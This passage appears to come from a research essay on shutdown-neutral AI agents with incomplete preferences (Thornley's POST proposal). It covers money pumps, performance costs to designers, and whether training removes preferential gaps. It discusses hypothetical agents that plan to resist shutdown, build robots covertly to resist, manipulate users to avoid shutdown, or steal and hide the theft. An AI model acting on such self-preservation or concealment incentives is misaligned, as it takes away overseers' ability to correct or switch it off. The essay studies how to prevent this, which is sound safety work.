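5. An agent that has filled its gaps has preferences about when it is shut down, and may act on them.

Thornley finds versions of this argument in the work of the AI researchers Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Wentworth and Lorell's contract argument has the same structure.

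The objection has to start from a loss by the agent's own standard, because the loss must give the agent a reason to act. Suppose someone tells the agent in Work or Steal that its theft cost the user $97 in expectation. The agent may already have known that, and it strictly prefers what it gets by stealing, so the figure gives it no reason to become a different kind of agent. Pointing out that some completion of its preferences ranks working first doesn't help either, because a completion with a large enough bonus for short lives ranks stealing first.

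The argument's first claim usually fails when outcomes are certain. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule and can foresee the trades doesn't lose by its own standards, and one that can't foresee them doesn't know what it missed.

Even an agent that foresees a loss may have better remedies than rewriting its preferences. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) gives six reasons why an artificial general intelligence whose preferences shift over time might leave them unchanged, at least at first. One is that it could arrange for its later self to have to do what it wants now. Another is that it could restrict what its later self knows, giving that self a reason to defer to the earlier one's better-informed judgement. Restricting knowledge fails if the later self will face too many possible situations for the earlier one to leave instructions for each.

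The prediction is also in some tension with another of Omohundro's claims. As *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) recounts, he argued that agents will be driven not to change their own goals. A paperclip-maker that came to want staples would make fewer paperclips, so its present goal gives it a reason not to change. This reason protects strict preferences much better than gaps, because an agent can fill a gap without reversing any preference it already has.

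However, a neutral agent has preferences to protect as well as gaps. Suppose that it expects to choose between allowing and resisting shutdown, and considers becoming an agent that maximises total paperclips. After that change it would resist, but it now strictly prefers what it would get by allowing shutdown. So its present preferences count against the change, even though its preferences between single trajectories don't.

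### The performance argument

The complaint doesn't require the agent to notice anything:

1. In some situations, a neutral agent gets people less than another agent would have got them.
2. The people deciding what to build care about the difference.
3. Nothing else about the neutral agent makes up for it.
4. So they should build the other agent.

Thorstad argues that people get less, and his coin-collecting examples establish this. He is more careful about whether anything makes up for the loss. He accepts that protecting privacy, reducing bias or limiting deepfakes can justify sacrificing some performance, but he doubts whether the evidence of shutdown resistance justifies sacrificing more.

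This argument depends on a loss to the designers, so it is just as strong if the agent loses nothing by its own standards. It is stronger if the agent stays neutral forever, because an agent that soon stopped being neutral would also stop passing up the $97, though its designers would then have a worse problem.

### What a completion can add

A completion-relative loss doesn't support either argument by itself. It gives the agent no motive, since the agent doesn't have the completed preferences. The designers lose nothing either, unless they happen to rank outcomes the same way. If they do, the performance argument can rest directly on their ranking.

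The critic could instead claim that the agent will later acquire the completed preferences. One commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* argued that even an agent with infinitely many gaps in its preferences is very close to an agent with none, because it lacks only a simple rule for breaking ties. In that case, the gaps would last only if the developers never gave the agent such a rule and it never developed one on its own.

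"Breaking ties" is a misleading description of a POST-agent, because the agent has a preferential gap between $1 and $1 million at different lengths. But the commenter is right that the missing rule could be as simple as counting dollars across all lengths. Whether training tends to produce that rule is an empirical question.

Still, the size of a completion-relative loss can help designers estimate how strong an agent's incentive to resist shutdown would be if it stopped being neutral. The paperclip agent gives up 0.6 expected paperclips by allowing shutdown, if we count total paperclips. While it remains neutral, any small disadvantage to resisting is enough to deter it. If it drifted into valuing total paperclips, its designers would need an extra penalty worth more than 0.6 paperclips to deter it. Thornley suggests several ways to make resistance less attractive, such as training in even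 a weak and patchy aversion to it, or pledging not to trade with agents that resist. Designers who doubt that the agent's lack of preference will last have a reason to make these disadvantages large.

### Five cases

The table applies the three standards to five choices. In the money pumps, the agent trades a long life worth 3 for a short one worth 1, then trades that for a long life worth 2. The middle column uses one completion, which ranks outcomes by the total number of dollars or paperclips, or by the expected number when outcomes are uncertain.

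| What the agent does | By its own preferences | By total dollars or paperclips | By its designers' overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paperclip-maker falls for a money pump | Loss | Loses 1 paperclip | No direct loss |
| A money-making agent falls for a money pump | Loss | Loses $1 | Loss |
| A paperclip-maker allows shutdown instead of resisting | No loss | Loses 0.6 paperclips | Gain |
| A money-making agent steals instead of working | No loss | Loses $97 | Loss |
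| A paperclip-maker abandons a plan to resist shutdown | Loss | Loses 1.1 paperclips | Gain |

Measured only by total dollars or paperclips, the agent's behavior results in a loss in every case. Someone who used only that measure would have to treat letting people switch off a paperclip-maker as the same kind of mistake as losing a customer's dollar.

The two money pumps have the same structure, and one matters directly to the designers only because of the agent's goal. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales concludes more generally that a formal model of how an advanced AI makes decisions is sometimes less important than what goals it is likely to have.

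The paperclip-maker's designers have an indirect reason to care about its lost paperclip. If the agent notices the loss and fills the gaps in its preferences, it may start to resist shutdown. So they should want it to avoid the money pump, even though this makes it slightly better at producing paperclips they don't want.

The standards disagree most clearly when the agent allows shutdown. The agent follows its preferences and the designers get what they built it for, so the only loss is by a ranking that neither of them uses. In Work or Steal, by contrast, the agent loses nothing by its own preferences, but the user has a complaint that no theorem about money pumps can resolve.

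### A plan to resist that the agent abandons

The stability argument is strongest in the last case, because the agent is actually worse off by the preferences it had at the start. Thornley uses these numbers to show that neutral agents violate Independence. Suppose the numbers count paperclips, and a coin toss decides whether the agent will get a chance to resist shutdown.

| | Short life | Long life | Chance of long life |
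|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, and the agent allows shutdown | 1 | 6 | 20% |
| Heads, and the agent resists | 1 | 5 | 80% |
| Tails | – | 1 | 100% |

If the coin lands heads, the agent allows shutdown, because that is just as good in a short life and one paperclip better in a long one. But before the toss, it prefers a plan to resist. A short life is worth one paperclip on either plan. The average long life is worth

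(0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 1) / 0.9 ≈ 2.78

if it plans to resist, and only

(0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 1) / 0.6 ≈ 1.83

if it plans to allow shutdown. Resisting makes the long lives that follow heads more common, so the poor ones that follow tails pull the average down less. The agent therefore prefers to resist until the coin lands heads, and then prefers not to.

The agent has lost something by the standard of its preferences before the toss, and a far-sighted agent could foresee the loss. Filling the gaps in its preferences wouldn't prevent this, because a neutral+ agent has complete preferences between all of these lotteries and changes its mind in the same way. Both agents change their minds because they ignore how likely each length of life is. To avoid the loss, the agent would have to take those probabilities into account or bind itself to its plan.

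Either remedy would be bad for the designers, because the plan is to resist shutdown. Thornley acknowledges the danger. He replies that the agent would probably find it difficult and costly to change its own preferences, and that a neutral agent would do so in the least costly way available, which is likely to be easy to spot. In his example, an agent can build a robot to resist shutdown on its behalf. It can build it secretly at a cost of 1, with a 1% chance of immediate shutdown, or openly at a cost of 0.5, with a 99% chance. A neutral agent builds it openly, because it won't accept any extra cost to avoid an early shutdown.

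This is reassuring when the method that takes little effort is also easy to notice. But a software agent that can edit its own instructions might find a method that takes little effort and is hard to notice. Thornley answers that in such cases the agent could hardly do better than to shut itself down immediately unless it got the very best news. Nearly all the poor outcomes would then occur at one very short lifespan, and the average outcome at every other lifespan would improve.

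He calls this "quite benign", and it is as far as resistance to shutdown goes. But an agent built to make money that did the same would almost never earn anything, so its designers would have a safe agent with the largest possible performance loss.

The case also complicates Thornley's answer to money pumps, which is to train resolute agents that make a plan and stick to it. An agent that stuck to *every* plan would resist shutdown after heads, even though by then it would strictly prefer not to. So designers need an agent that sticks to its plan only when its present preferences don't settle the choice. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, works this way.

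### Is irrationality a defect in itself?

A critic could reject this way of sorting losses and argue that an agent is badly made if it foreseeably loses by its own standards, whether or not anyone else is worse off.

Thornley replies that he is using ideas from decision theory to design and train artificial agents, which he calls *constructive decision theory*. Decision theorists have usually started with conditions that seem rational and worked out how a rational person would choose. Thornley instead starts with the behaviour he wants, an agent that allows shutdown, and looks for a few simple conditions that together imply it. He proposes to train agents to meet some of these conditions, such as POST, and expects competent agents to meet the others anyway. If the resulting agent has to do something that philosophers call irrational, such as letting its past affect its choices, he only needs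 that behaviour to be possible.

I think this is right about which loss matters. The agent that abandons its plan after heads is arguably irrational, but people can switch it off. A designer who fixed the irrationality just to make the agent rational would get one that resists shutdown.

But Thornley can't set rationality aside completely, because he relies on it elsewhere. His argument that competent agents never treat any length of life as impossible assumes that they update their beliefs by conditioning on their evidence. He expects this partly because an agent that updates in any other way will accept a package of bets that guarantees a loss. That is a money-pump argument about beliefs, and an agent could escape it by planning ahead and refusing one of the bets, much as it escapes money pumps for incomplete preferences.

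Thornley has other reasons to expect agents to update by conditioning, including proofs that it does best for accuracy. Still, if the threat of a sure loss is weak evidence about whether agents will keep their preferential gaps, it is also weak evidence about how they will update their beliefs. For an engineer, the better evidence in both cases is what training produces. Thornley sometimes argues this way, as when he says users will train a coffee-fetching agent not to bribe the barista.

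### When developers train the gaps away

A loss to the designer gives developers a motive to change the agent, even though the agent has no motive to change itself. If neutral agents earn less, developers may retrain them to earn more, and the retraining may remove the gaps in their preferences. The performance argument then becomes a reason to doubt that the design is stable.

Wentworth and Lorell say that a designer or a training algorithm might complete an agent's preferences on its behalf. One of their commenters thought such outside intervention was the main reason to expect coherent agents at all. An agent with circular preferences could keep paying small sums to trade in a circle forever, getting what it prefers at every step. It would stop only if something outside it selected against the losses.

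Ordinary feedback from a user who would rather have $100 than $1 would push the agent towards the longer life. We can calculate how much pressure it would take to remove the gap in a simple case. Suppose that an agent goes through two rounds of the training that Cullen and colleagues used, with two lengths of life on offer and λ set to 0.8. It always collects as much as it can at the length it chooses. It earns 1 in the first round. In the second, it earns about 0.89 if it repeats the first length and 1.12 if it switches. Now suppose that the developers add a bonus β each time it picks the longer life. If it picks the longer life with probability *p* in each round, its expected reward is

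1 + 0.89 × (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²) + 1.12 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2β*p*.

With no bonus, the agent does best by choosing the longer life half the time. A bonus of β raises the best probability of choosing it, *p*, to about ½ + β/0.447, up to a maximum of 1. A bonus of 0.1 raises *p* to about 72%, and a bonus of about 0.22, less than a quarter of what the agent earns in the first round, makes it choose the longer life every time. By Thornley's definition, the agent then prefers the longer life.

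Developers who want to keep the gap can lower λ, which increases the penalty for repeating a length. With λ at 0.5, the bonus has to reach about 0.71 to remove the gap. A real network may not learn the best policy, so these figures only show how the two rewards trade off.

The gaps could also disappear without anyone deciding to remove them. Developers might reward the agent for its total earnings instead of penalising each kind of reckless choice separately. That would also teach the agent to value staying on longer. A company with impatient customers would be tempted to take this shortcut.

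Thornley told Wentworth and Lorell that far-sighted designers should arrange for their agents' preferences to stay incomplete. This is good advice, but developers have to be willing to take it. Their motive to fill the gaps in an agent's preferences is at least easier to deal with than a motive inside the agent would be. If every capable agent had its own reason to fill its gaps, developers could do little about it. A developer's motive has an effect only when the developer trains the agent differently, and customers, insurers and regulators can influence that decision. Developers have less reason to fill the gaps when the performance loss is smaller, so penalties that stop an agent from stealing also help to protect its neutrality.

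### Developer, user and public

So far, "the designer" has meant anyone who wants the agent to do well and be easy to switch off. But the developer who trains the agent, the user who pays for it and the public affected by what it does may rank outcomes differently.

They may disagree, even if neither has miscalculated, because they bear different shares of the harm. If a neutral design costs $97 and a misaligned agent would do $10,000 of damage, neutrality is worth having once the chance of misalignment passes about 1%. Suppose the developer bears the whole $97 but would pay for only a tenth of the damage. Its threshold is then 97/1,097, or about 9%. If the chance of misalignment is 3%, the developer does better by building the ordinary agent. That decision costs the people who would bear the other $9,000 of damage an expected $270, and they get none of the $97.

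They can also disagree about a single choice. In Work or Steal, Thornley measures the agent's success by the user's bank balance, but he describes the theft as a choice "that we humans don't like", which is a different standard. If the agent could also steal $2 and cover its tracks, for expected takings of $100.50, a dishonest user would rank the hidden theft first, honest work second and open theft last. The victim would rank honest work first, open theft second and hidden theft last. So when a neutral agent steals openly instead of hiding the theft, the user loses $97.50 in expectation, but the victim has a better chance of getting the money back.

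The developer and the user might even disagree about whether to shut the agent down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a game between an AI and the person it assists. Blocking the shutdown should always be a dominated choice for the AI if the person wants it to shut down, and so should causing the shutdown if the person wants it to continue. But suppose the developer wants to retire an agent and the user wants it to finish her tax return. An agent that leaves the shutdown button alone meets both requirements, because it neither blocks the shutdown the developer wants nor causes one the user doesn't want.

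Neutrality has an advantage here because the agent doesn't need to work out whose wishes about shutdown should count. Thornley makes a related point about training agents to dislike resisting shutdown instead. Whether an action counts as resistance depends partly on what people want. For example, an agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, while one that avoids it by satisfying her isn't. POST doesn't require the agent to learn that distinction. But the agent still needs preferences between lives of the same length, and someone has to choose them.

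Wentworth and Lorell would expect the parties to agree on a contract that combined their rankings into one, as the two friends did with the pizza. They note that this may fail if the parties have different beliefs, although bets or insurance might help. Developers and the public may well have different beliefs about the chance of misalignment. One commenter added that bargaining can fail even between rational parties, citing a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. The theorem shows that when a buyer and a seller each have private information about what a deal is worth to them, no voluntary and unsubsidised way of bargaining can guarantee that they make every worthwhile deal. A developer that has tested its own agents has this kind of private information. In addition, most of the people who would be harmed if those agents went wrong will never be asked to agree to a contract.
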